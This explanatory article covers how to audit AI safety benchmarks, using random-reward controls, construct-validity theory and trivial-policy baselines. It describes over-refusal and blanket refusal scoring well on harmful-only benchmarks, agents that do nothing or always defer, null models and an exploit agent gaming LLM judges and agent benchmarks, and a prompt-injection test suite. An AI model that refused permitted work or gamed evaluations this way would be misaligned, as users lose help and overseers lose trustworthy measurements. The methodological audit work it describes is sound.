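# Auditing safety benchmarks for success that any reward would have produced

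## What it means that any reward would have produced a safe result

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI language model handles requests that could lead to harm. Developers run these tests before and after training a model, and often cite a higher score as evidence that the training made the model safer. An auditor checking that conclusion has to rule out, among other things, that the score would have risen whatever the training rewarded. If it would have, the higher score is no evidence that the developers' chosen reward worked. This question became pressing after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2026) reported that a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a test when its answers were rewarded at random, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

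### Benchmarks and training

A benchmark consists of items, a scorer and a rule for combining the scorer's verdicts into one number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an item as a single question or problem. In a safety benchmark, the typical item is a harmful request. The scorer may be a person, but for thousands of responses it is usually a program, often another language model.

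The last step can be simple, as it is for two common safety scores. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) defines the refusal rate as the number of responses containing refusal keywords, such as "As a language model", divided by the number of queries. Its other safety score is the share of responses that Meta's LlamaGuard classifier labels safe. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which the model gives the harmful help, so lower is better.

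The correct response depends on the item. The judge instructions in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) treat a response to a harmful request as non-compliant if it "refuses, redirects, or stays too vague". For XSTest, the paper uses harmless prompts, and the judge marks an answer as correct and a refusal as a mistake.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in stages. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Preference labels record which of two or more responses a person or another model judged better. Developers can use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any new response a numerical score for quality. In reinforcement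 learning, the language model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward can come from a reward model, a judge or an automatic check of the answer.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one such algorithm. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average, scales the difference by how widely the group's rewards vary, and makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. A response's reward matters only relative to the others in its group, so rewards assigned by coin toss still change the model when some responses get a 1 and others get a 0.

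### The inference and its rivals

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a recent result of the kind that needs auditing. It trained two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, with GRPO, using a safety judge's probability as the reward. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell to 0.040 and 0.153 for Llama, and to about a fifth of its level before training for Qwen. The natural reading is that the models learned safety, an inference of the form "we trained for X, the safety score rose, so the model learned X".

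The conclusion can be false even if the first two steps are true. The same study found that all 15 saved versions of Llama trained on this reward lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, so training had changed more than how the model handled harmful requests. Adding a helpfulness term to the reward removed most of this drop in helpfulness. There are four rival explanations for a higher safety score, and more than one can be true at once.

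Training of any kind may change the safety score, because fine-tuning alters the whole model, including parts unrelated to the task. *DataRx* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can make models more vulnerable to harmful prompts, by an amount that varies with the training settings. Safety can also improve. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) describes a method that protects safety during later fine-tuning by preserving how the original model handles chosen safety-related tokens (words or word fragments). Safety could still improve with random tokens in place of the chosen ones. The paper suggests that preserving almost any part of the original model may help maintain its safety behavior, though it describes the mechanism as uncertain.

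The starting model may already have had the behaviour. Lambert describes a view of post-training as elicitation, in which training amplifies useful behaviour the model acquired earlier. He thinks this view fits light post-training better than the heavy training of the most advanced models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the starting model's effect. They took two saved versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, and trained both on the same stored responses to mathematics problems with the same random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times. On responses written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On responses written by the earlier version, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Both versions received identical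 responses and rewards, so the difference between them must come from the models themselves. The experiment tested mathematics rather than safety, but a model that already refuses some harmful requests could plausibly come to refuse more of them in much the same way.

The scoring rule may reward behaviour that is easier to achieve than safety. If every item is a harmful request and the scorer counts refusals, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) likewise concludes from a survey of refusal benchmarks that the refusal rate alone cannot represent both safety and helpfulness.

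Finally, the test items may contain shortcuts, which are features that let a model find the right answer without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Suppose one team wrote the harmful items as blunt commands and another wrote the harmless ones as polite questions. A model could then sort them by tone without considering the content of the requests.

### Total gain and reward-specific gain

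Two subtractions quantify the first pair of rival explanations. Both start from the score after training with the intended reward, which expresses what the developers want the model to learn.

- Total gain = score after the intended reward − score of the starting model.
- Reward-specific gain = score after the intended reward − score after a random reward.

A random reward is drawn by chance, independently of what the model wrote, while the rest of training stays the same. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses the simplest version, in which each response receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

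On an invented benchmark where higher scores are safer, a model scores 62 before training. It scores 81 after training with the intended reward, and a second copy scores 78 after training with a random reward. The total gain is 81 − 62 = 19 points, and the reward-specific gain is 81 − 78 = 3 points. The other 16 points (78 − 62) appeared even when the reward carried no information about which responses were safe. If a developer reports only the 19-point gain, readers may credit all of it to the intended reward, although only 3 points, or about 16% of the gain, depend on that reward.

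The subtraction estimates only how much of the score would have been missing if the reward had been random. The two copies may still have reached their scores in different ways. The intended reward might have taught the first copy a good deal about harm, while the second reached 78 by refusing all kinds of requests more often. To find out, an auditor has to look at the responses or run a different test.

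The reward-specific gain, measured as the gap between the model trained with the intended reward and the one trained with a placebo, can exceed the total gain over the baseline. This happens when the placebo training damages the model. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of whether models can judge when the evidence is sufficient for an answer, reports a false refusal rate of 8.9% at baseline, 1.1% after training with the intended reward and 91.1% after placebo training. The intended reward therefore lowered false refusals by 7.8 points relative to the baseline and by 90.0 points relative to the placebo. Anyone who saw only the second figure would think the reward had transformed the model, when most of the gap came from the increase in false refusals under the placebo.

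For this reason, publishing all the scores is better than publishing a single difference. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) comes close to doing this. It reports the final score minus the starting score for each training reward and includes shuffled-reward runs in the same table. One set of five shuffled runs gained 0.035, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.063.

### Two questions that need separate answers

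Reward-specific gain helps to show whether the result depended on the particular reward used. It does not show whether the benchmark can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and a result can fail on either count alone.

| | The result depends on this reward | The result does not depend on this reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The benchmark can distinguish safe from unsafe models** | The score is evidence that this reward made the model safer | The model may be safer, but the reward does not deserve the credit |
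| **The benchmark cannot distinguish them** | The reward changed the model, but the change may be blanket refusal or a shortcut | The score is evidence neither of safety nor of an effect of the reward |

The lower left cell is easy to overlook because a large reward-specific gain looks like success. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that could produce this result. When an ambiguous request comes with an image, a refusal earns 2.0 and an answer earns 0.5, whatever the image contains. This reward would encourage a model to refuse ambiguous requests, and a random reward would not. The two copies would then differ because of the reward, and a benchmark that contained only harmful requests would record that difference as a gain in safety.

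Better test items can reveal excessive refusal. XSTest, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains, pairs safe and unsafe prompts of similar structure, so a model gains nothing on the safe half by refusing everything. But if a random reward raised the score on both halves as much as the intended one did, the developers would still have no evidence that their choice of reward mattered, even though the model had improved.

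### The negative control

The random-reward run is what experimental scientists call a negative control, a condition in which the claimed cause is absent, so any effect that remains must come from elsewhere. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) credit Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term in epidemiology. Lipsitch's group took the idea from laboratory researchers, who often leave out or neutralise a key ingredient as a check.

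*Causal inference with observational data* (2021) gives an example. In population data, smoking is associated with suicide and, just as strongly, with homicide. Smoking might well cause suicide, but a causal link to homicide is not plausible. Whatever produces the association with homicide could also be producing the one with suicide.

Laboratory experiments often include both negative and positive controls. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. The biofilm should grow when researchers add no compound, the negative control, and should not grow at all when they add an antibiotic known to work, the positive control. If either expectation fails, the results for the new compounds are in doubt. A safety audit also needs both controls.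 A random reward serves as the negative control, and models already known to be safe or unsafe can serve as the positive control, because a benchmark that gives them all the same score cannot detect the difference it is meant to measure.

Hunter and colleagues also explain why what an experiment measures depends on the comparison it uses. To learn how caffeine affects blood pressure, researchers would compare coffee with decaf. Comparing coffee with water would also measure the effects of everything else in coffee, and comparing it with drinking nothing would add the effect of drinking any fluid. Total gain is like the comparison with drinking nothing, while reward-specific gain is like the comparison with decaf.

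According to Bots and colleagues, a usable negative control must have no causal link of the kind under study and must share the sources of bias that could distort the main comparison. A random reward meets both conditions if it carries no information about the responses and if the prompts, algorithm, number of updates and scorer all match the main run. An untrained copy of the model meets only the first condition, because it never went through training.

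Researchers can remove the link between reward and behaviour in several ways. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), one copy of a model earns rewards that depend on its answers, while a second copy receives the same rewards, episode by episode, whatever it answers. Rewarding the second copy by coin toss would not guarantee the same sequence. The paper lists other possible reasons for a difference between the copies, including the answers the first copy had practised. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) addresses this difficulty with four controls for different explanations. One shuffles the labels supplied by a teacher model, a second does so while keeping the set of chosen words the same, and another does not use the teacher at all.

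A negative control can mislead in both directions. *Negative controls* (2023), a paper on the method's caveats, warns that an effect in the control may have a source that does not affect the main comparison, and that a result near zero may hide two biases that cancel out. In a safety audit, a random reward might make a model refuse more harmful requests but also write less coherently, so that the judge's score hardly changes. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. For the invented benchmark above, researchers would decide before either run how many points a random reward could add and still count as having no effect.

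## Stating what the benchmark score is supposed to measure

A control can refute a claim only if someone has stated it. On the invented benchmark from the previous section, only 3 of the 19 points gained depended on the intended reward. That counts heavily against the claim that the developers' reward made the model safer, but not against the weaker claim that the trained model is safer than the starting model. Developers who never wrote down their claim can switch to the weaker one after seeing the random-reward result.

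An auditor begins by writing down the construct, the score and the use, before anyone runs a control. The construct is the attribute that evaluators want the score to reflect, such as the tendency to decline harmful requests. The score is the number, together with the items, the scorer and the rule that produce it. The use is the decision that someone will base on the number, such as whether to release a model or which of two training methods to keep.

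Auditors cannot assume that a benchmark's creators had the same use in mind. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. The developers hoped that others would use the benchmarks to compare models, track progress and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone did. Those in industry based their own safety evaluations on internal tests, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

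### Constructs and the predictions they make

The theory comes from psychological testing, where researchers also study attributes that they cannot observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to affect their test performance. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable behaviour, which together they called a nomological network. Some of these laws must involve observations, or no result could count against the construct.

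One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a statement about sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. Once someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. If the test measures academic ambition instead, a threat to the students' finances should give a different result from a threat to their grades, and scores should be related to career aims. If researchers find almost no correlation with career aims, social class or values, they can fairly safely reject ambition as the explanation.

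A 90% refusal rate describes one model's responses to one set of items. Anyone who says that the model tends to decline harmful requests is also predicting that it will still decline when a user rewords the request, and that it will answer harmless requests that look similar. If the model refuses anything containing an alarming word, the second prediction is false.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory, but only if they test the revised version on fresh data. Suppose a model turns out to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Its developers could redefine the construct as general caution, but they would need a new test to support the new claim.

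Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching comes closest to the problem of auditing a trained model. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the pupil's intellectual work at school also improves, and a poor one if only test-taking improves. Training a language model resembles coaching, so a higher benchmark score should count as a gain in the construct only if evidence from outside the benchmark supports it. This is also why they wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

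### Irrelevant influences and missing content

Messick named two main threats to construct validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct produces consistent differences in scores.

Irrelevant influences can make scores too low or too high. A history test with difficult wording underestimates what poor readers know. Clues in the wording or format that reveal the right answer make scores too high, as do shortcuts in a safety benchmark. Messick also counted response sets among these influences. A response set is a habit of answering in a particular way whatever the question, and a model that refuses every request has an extreme one.

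Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, a weak language model asked for malicious software may try to write it but produce code that does not run. This incompetence is relevant if the construct is how dangerous the model's output is, because broken code is less dangerous. If the construct is instead the model's tendency to decline harmful requests, the incompetence is irrelevant, and a judge that marks the broken code as safe inflates the score. An auditor cannot tell whether the incompetence is relevant until the developers have named the construct.

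### Where Borsboom and Kane disagree

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, a correlation with other measures may be evidence of validity, but a test without the causal link is not valid.

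In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score and do with it. Anyone proposing an interpretation or use should set out the argument that leads from the test responses to the conclusion, including every assumption. Validation means checking whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible.

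Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the test, which either measures an attribute or does not, however anyone later uses the score. Kane instead assesses the conclusions drawn from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. He has also resisted building validation on causal theories because causal inference is difficult. Defenders of the causal view reply that this difficulty is no reason to leave causation out of the theory. They seem right about what measurement means, but an evaluator who cannot yet establish the cause still has to decide how far to trust a score, and Kane's approach offers a way to do so.

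To show that a refusal benchmark is valid under the causal definition, researchers would need evidence that the model has a general tendency to decline harmful requests and that strengthening or weakening this tendency changes the score. The model might instead have separate habits for requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, in which case its average refusal rate would not measure any single attribute. To test the causal link, researchers would have to change the tendency while holding other influences constant, such as the model's sensitivity to alarming words. If training with a random reward increased refusals, the benchmark could still be valid under this definition, because the training might have strengthened the tendency by accident.

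Kane's approach would require an argument with several steps:

- The responses that the scorer counts as refusals really do withhold the harmful help.
- The benchmark's requests represent the requests that matter for the decision.
- The model behaves in the same way outside the test.
- The score is high enough to justify the decision.

How much evidence each step needs depends on how the benchmark will be used. A benchmark might be good enough for choosing between two saved versions of a model in a laboratory but too weak to support a public release, a decision that depends much more on how real users phrase their requests.

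The professional standards for educational and psychological testing in the United States define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, regards joining meaning and use in one definition as progress. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the two concerns are incompatible, since support for what a score means differs from support for applying it. An audit does not have to settle the dispute, but it should record construct and use separately, because evidence can support one without supporting the other. For example, a refusal score might predict which models will cause trouble after release even if nobody knows what attribute it measures.

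### From psychology to machine learning

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this theory to computer systems that make or inform decisions about people. They argue that computer scientists often confuse a construct with its operationalization, the procedure that makes it measurable. In one of their cases, American health systems used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The models predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated it as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

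Jacobs and Wallach also describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They ask researchers to state which understanding they have adopted, but do not require everyone to agree before anyone measures it. Stating it separates disputes about values from disputes about measurement. Safety raises the same problem. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

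The scorer is also part of the operationalization. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes systematic errors, which threaten validity, from random errors, which threaten reliability (the consistency of repeated measurements). A judge that mistakes every apology for a refusal makes a systematic error, which collecting more responses will not correct.

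### What benchmark papers report

Two large reviews suggest that many benchmark papers leave unclear what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

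Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, for example in defining "harmlessness". About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some of these figures rest on difficult judgements. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers probably find it harder to agree on whether a definition is contested than on whether a paper reports a statistical test. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, so the figures describe language-model benchmarks in general.

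In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from conferences and preprints, defining safety broadly to include fairness and privacy. Only 38% of the benchmarks grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. 68% tested single-turn exchanges, in which the model receives one message and gives one response. These benchmarks underrepresent the construct if it includes how a model behaves when a user leads it towards harm over a long conversation.

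The benchmarks also combined results in ways that hid differences that matter for safety. Yu and colleagues found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

The researchers stopped adding benchmarks when new ones revealed no new patterns, so their sample was not a random draw from all safety benchmarks. They describe their counts as indicative, and the percentages are best read as rough evidence that the problems are widespread.

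### An unclear construct in the training data

What a benchmark is supposed to measure can be unclear before anyone runs it. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a large public collection of preference labels that developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, paid workers tried to provoke a language model into harmful responses. They compared two responses and picked the more harmful one, so the other became the preferred, "harmless" response. Anthropic did not give the workers a definition of harm because it wanted more varied material. The resulting prompts ranged from violent crime to a question about alphabet soup.

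In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations with preferred responses in the harmless part. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to perform, by writing nonsense, repeating the question, misunderstanding it or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them because the alternative was worse.

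The labels therefore recorded which response was less harmful, which is different from recording whether a response was harmless. A model can still learn from comparing two bad responses which one is worse, but when so many preferred responses are failures, the labels also reward incompetence. The auditors sorted the responses themselves and labelled each conversation once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement. Someone who considered a request for clarification acceptable would move some responses out of the unhelpful group, but the harmful share would stay the same.

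Chehbouni and colleagues then took three older models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training. They trained one copy of each on only the helpful part of the dataset and another on the full dataset. They tested the copies on the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
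|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 1.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.98% | 0.13% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.54% | 25.95% |

Adding the harmless data greatly improved results on unsafe prompts, but the models also refused many more safe prompts, and some of the apparent refusals may have been confusion. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the GPT-2 copy trained on the full dataset and 0.1% of those from the other copy, and the researchers noticed more responses in which models apologised for not understanding. A search for key phrases cannot reliably distinguish these apologies from refusals.

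The refusals also depended on which groups of people a prompt mentioned. The GPT-2 copy trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". When the researchers removed training examples whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.74% to 23.18%. This suggests that part of the rise in GPT-2's refusals came from associations with particular words. The same change made little difference to Pythia.

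### Turning "the model is safer" into a testable claim

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that helps researchers state what a score is supposed to measure. The framework starts with a background concept, which covers all the meanings that different people give to a term. Researchers choose one precise meaning for their purpose, build an instrument to measure it, and take measurements. Concluding that "the model is safer" applies those measurements to the whole background concept instead of the one meaning the researchers chose.

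Suppose a developer makes this claim about the GPT-2 copy trained on the full dataset. A testable version would fill in four parts.

| Part of the claim | Stated version |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model declines unsafe requests and still answers safe ones |
| Population of requests | Single prompts of the kinds found in XSTest |
| Comparison | The same base model trained on the helpful part alone |
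| Result that would refute it | Refusals of unsafe prompts do not rise, or refusals of safe prompts rise by more than 5 percentage points |

The published results refute this claim. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 61.2 points, as the developer would hope, but refusals of safe prompts rose by 33.6 points. Pythia and OPT would also fail, because their refusals of safe prompts rose by 15.9 and 25.8 points. The 5-point limit is invented for this example. In a real audit, the developer would have to set a limit before seeing any results. The limit should depend on the intended use. For example, a medical information service could tolerate fewer needless refusals than a children's game.

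The claim should also specify which requests it covers. A claim about XSTest prompts does not necessarily extend to what users ask, because a benchmark may contain many requests that are rare in practice. Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 95.1% of a benchmark's requests involving hate or toxicity and 80.6% of those involving sexual content. Its failure rate was about four times as high for sexual content. They then multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They estimated that the model would fail to refuse about 7 requests per 100,000 queries for hate and toxicity and 1,150 per 100,000 for sexual content, more than 150 times as many. These estimates are rough, since they assume that the model treats users' requests the same way as the benchmark's.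 To make a claim about deployment, a developer would need to weight the items in a similar way or else limit the claim to the benchmark.

The comparison determines what the result can be credited to. Comparing the two GPT-2 copies tests the effect of adding the harmless part of the dataset, including its prompts, responses and labels. This comparison cannot show that the workers' preferences in particular made the difference. A claim about the reward itself needs a comparison with a random reward. An example is "the model trained with the intended reward will score at least 5 points higher than a copy trained with a random reward". The 3-point difference on the invented benchmark would refute that claim.

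## Scoring policies that make no safety judgement

A benchmark that gives high scores for ignoring the requests cannot test even a carefully worded claim. An auditor can look for this fault before anyone trains a model by scoring constant policies on the benchmark. A policy is a rule for choosing a response to each item, and a constant policy gives the same response to every item. The check requires only running the scorer.

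| Policy | Response | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | "I can't help with that" | The benchmark has too few harmless requests |
| Always comply | A fixed text that agrees to help | Too few harmful requests, or a judge that passes agreement without content |
| Always "unsafe" | The label "unsafe" | The score gives too little weight to harmless items |
| Empty response | Nothing at all | The scorer treats silence as success |
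| Random answer | A label chosen by coin toss | Guessing is enough to score well |

The random policy varies its responses but, like a constant policy, ignores the items completely. Auditors should score these policies with the benchmark's official code, because a published formula may not specify how to score a blank or unreadable response.

### Why F1 rewards the answer "unsafe"

In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what an AI agent did, called traces, and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of traces labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the model labels unsafe.

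F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a share p of the traces is unsafe and a policy labels every trace unsafe. It catches all the unsafe traces, so recall is 1. A share p of its labels is correct, so precision is p. Substituting these values gives:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to the 571 traces in the current version of R-Judge, of which 52.7% are unsafe. The constant policy scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Of the 21 models that gave enough usable labels, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

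A policy could also answer "unsafe" at random with probability q. Its precision would be about p, the share of traces that are unsafe, and its recall about q, so its F1 would be about 2pq / (p + q). This rises with q, so always answering "unsafe" scores highest among policies that ignore the traces. Its F1 depends heavily on p. It would be 0.947 if 90% of the traces were unsafe and 0.333 if 20% were. An F1 of 0.80 could therefore be well above or well below the score from always answering "unsafe".

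F1 behaves this way because it has no term for harmless traces that a model labels correctly. Harmless traces affect F1 only when the model labels them unsafe, which lowers precision. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of trace equal weight by averaging recall and specificity, the share of harmless traces that the model labels safe. A policy that labels each trace unsafe with probability q has a recall of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any q.

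| Policy or model | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Always "safe" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.702 | 0.76 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the specificity and balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues published. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest specificity of any model, but its F1 was only 0.012 above the constant policy's because it missed nearly half of the unsafe traces. Llama 3.1 8B had about the same F1, although it labelled 96% of the harmless traces unsafe.

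Wang and colleagues describe all five models that ranked below the constant policy as able to tell safe traces from unsafe ones. That is generous to Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy was 0.51, where chance is 0.5. But GPT-4.1 nano reached 0.59 and still ranked below a policy that gives every trace the same label without reading it. The problem is a known weakness of F1, and the traces themselves may be good. The audit recommends publishing the full counts of correct and incorrect labels and not relying on F1 alone where correct "safe" labels matter.

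### Agents that do nothing

Benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can reward inaction. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and the scorer checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The agent should refuse some requests, such as one for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket and declines, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that never responds also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

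Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counted these empty responses as successes. A do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, on which OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 35%. The researchers also built a checklist for agent benchmarks that includes reporting a trivial agent's score. Only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed met this requirement.

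The repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* now includes a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench. Some copies of the benchmark may lack the patch, so anyone using it should run a do-nothing agent on their own copy.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a related fault in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which asks agents to collect and clean trade records. An empty data file with a tidy description and activity log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file, because the scorer never compared the records with the true ones. The program around the model also handled most of the task, including retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude each scored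 97.5. Correcting the scorer alone left all the models tied. When the researchers also gave the program's work to the models, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

These benchmarks measure competence, but a similar problem affects AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated its safety score as 1 minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent met. A failed attempt therefore counts as safe, and an agent that does nothing should score close to 1. The official scorer records refusals separately, but this score does not include them.

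Unreadable output causes a different problem in InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. The audit's main InjecAgent score used only valid responses, which made up 38.7% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. If the model with the lowest share resisted 90% of the attacks to which it gave a valid response, its rate over all attacks would be about 35% if every invalid response counted as a failure and about 96% if every one counted as safe. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated both limits.

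An agent can also avoid harm by always asking the user what to do. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that could have harmful consequences and runs each task five times. Its safety score is the share of tasks with no violation in any attempt, so an agent that always stopped to ask would score 100%. The benchmark counts deferrals separately from tasks that the agent completes safely, so this behavior is visible in the results.

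### Fixed text and language-model judges

A constant response can also score highly when a language model is the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested "null models", which return the same irrelevant text to every instruction. One had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Null models also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, two other tests of general chat quality. These scores would have put them among the top-ranked models.

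The researchers were trying to cheat the judges, and an ordinary apology would presumably have won far fewer comparisons. An auditor who tries only a plain refusal and sees a low score has therefore not shown that the judge is hard to fool. The figures also come from 2024 judges and benchmark versions, so they are weak evidence about a current judge. By 2026, researchers had used similar attacks on agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that an agent built to exploit weaknesses scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task.

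### Blanket refusal and harmless requests

Blanket refusal gets full marks when every item is a harmful request, and some models come close to this policy. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a "safety teacher", a model whose internal activity the researchers had adjusted ("steered") towards refusal. It refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, yet it would probably rank near the top on a benchmark of harmful requests. The student models that learned from it did not show the same excessive refusal on these instructions.

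XSTest and OR-Bench both test whether models refuse harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A policy that always refuses gets every safe prompt wrong and scores 200 out of 450, or 44%, while one that always complies scores 250, or 56%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Safe requests do not help much if the score gives them too little weight. Adding HarmBench's 400 harmful requests to XSTest makes 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, so a model that always refuses would be correct on 71% of the combined set. Using only XSTest's safe requests creates the opposite problem, because a model that always complies gets full marks. Reporting refusal rates for safe and unsafe requests separately avoids both problems.

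The harmless requests must also resemble the harmful ones, because a model could answer every mathematics problem and still refuse anyone who asks how to kill a computer process. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured refusals on seven standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and programming, and on the safe prompts of XSTest, which contain sensitive words. It found that one existing safety method, Deep Alignment, often refused 10% or more of harmless requests.

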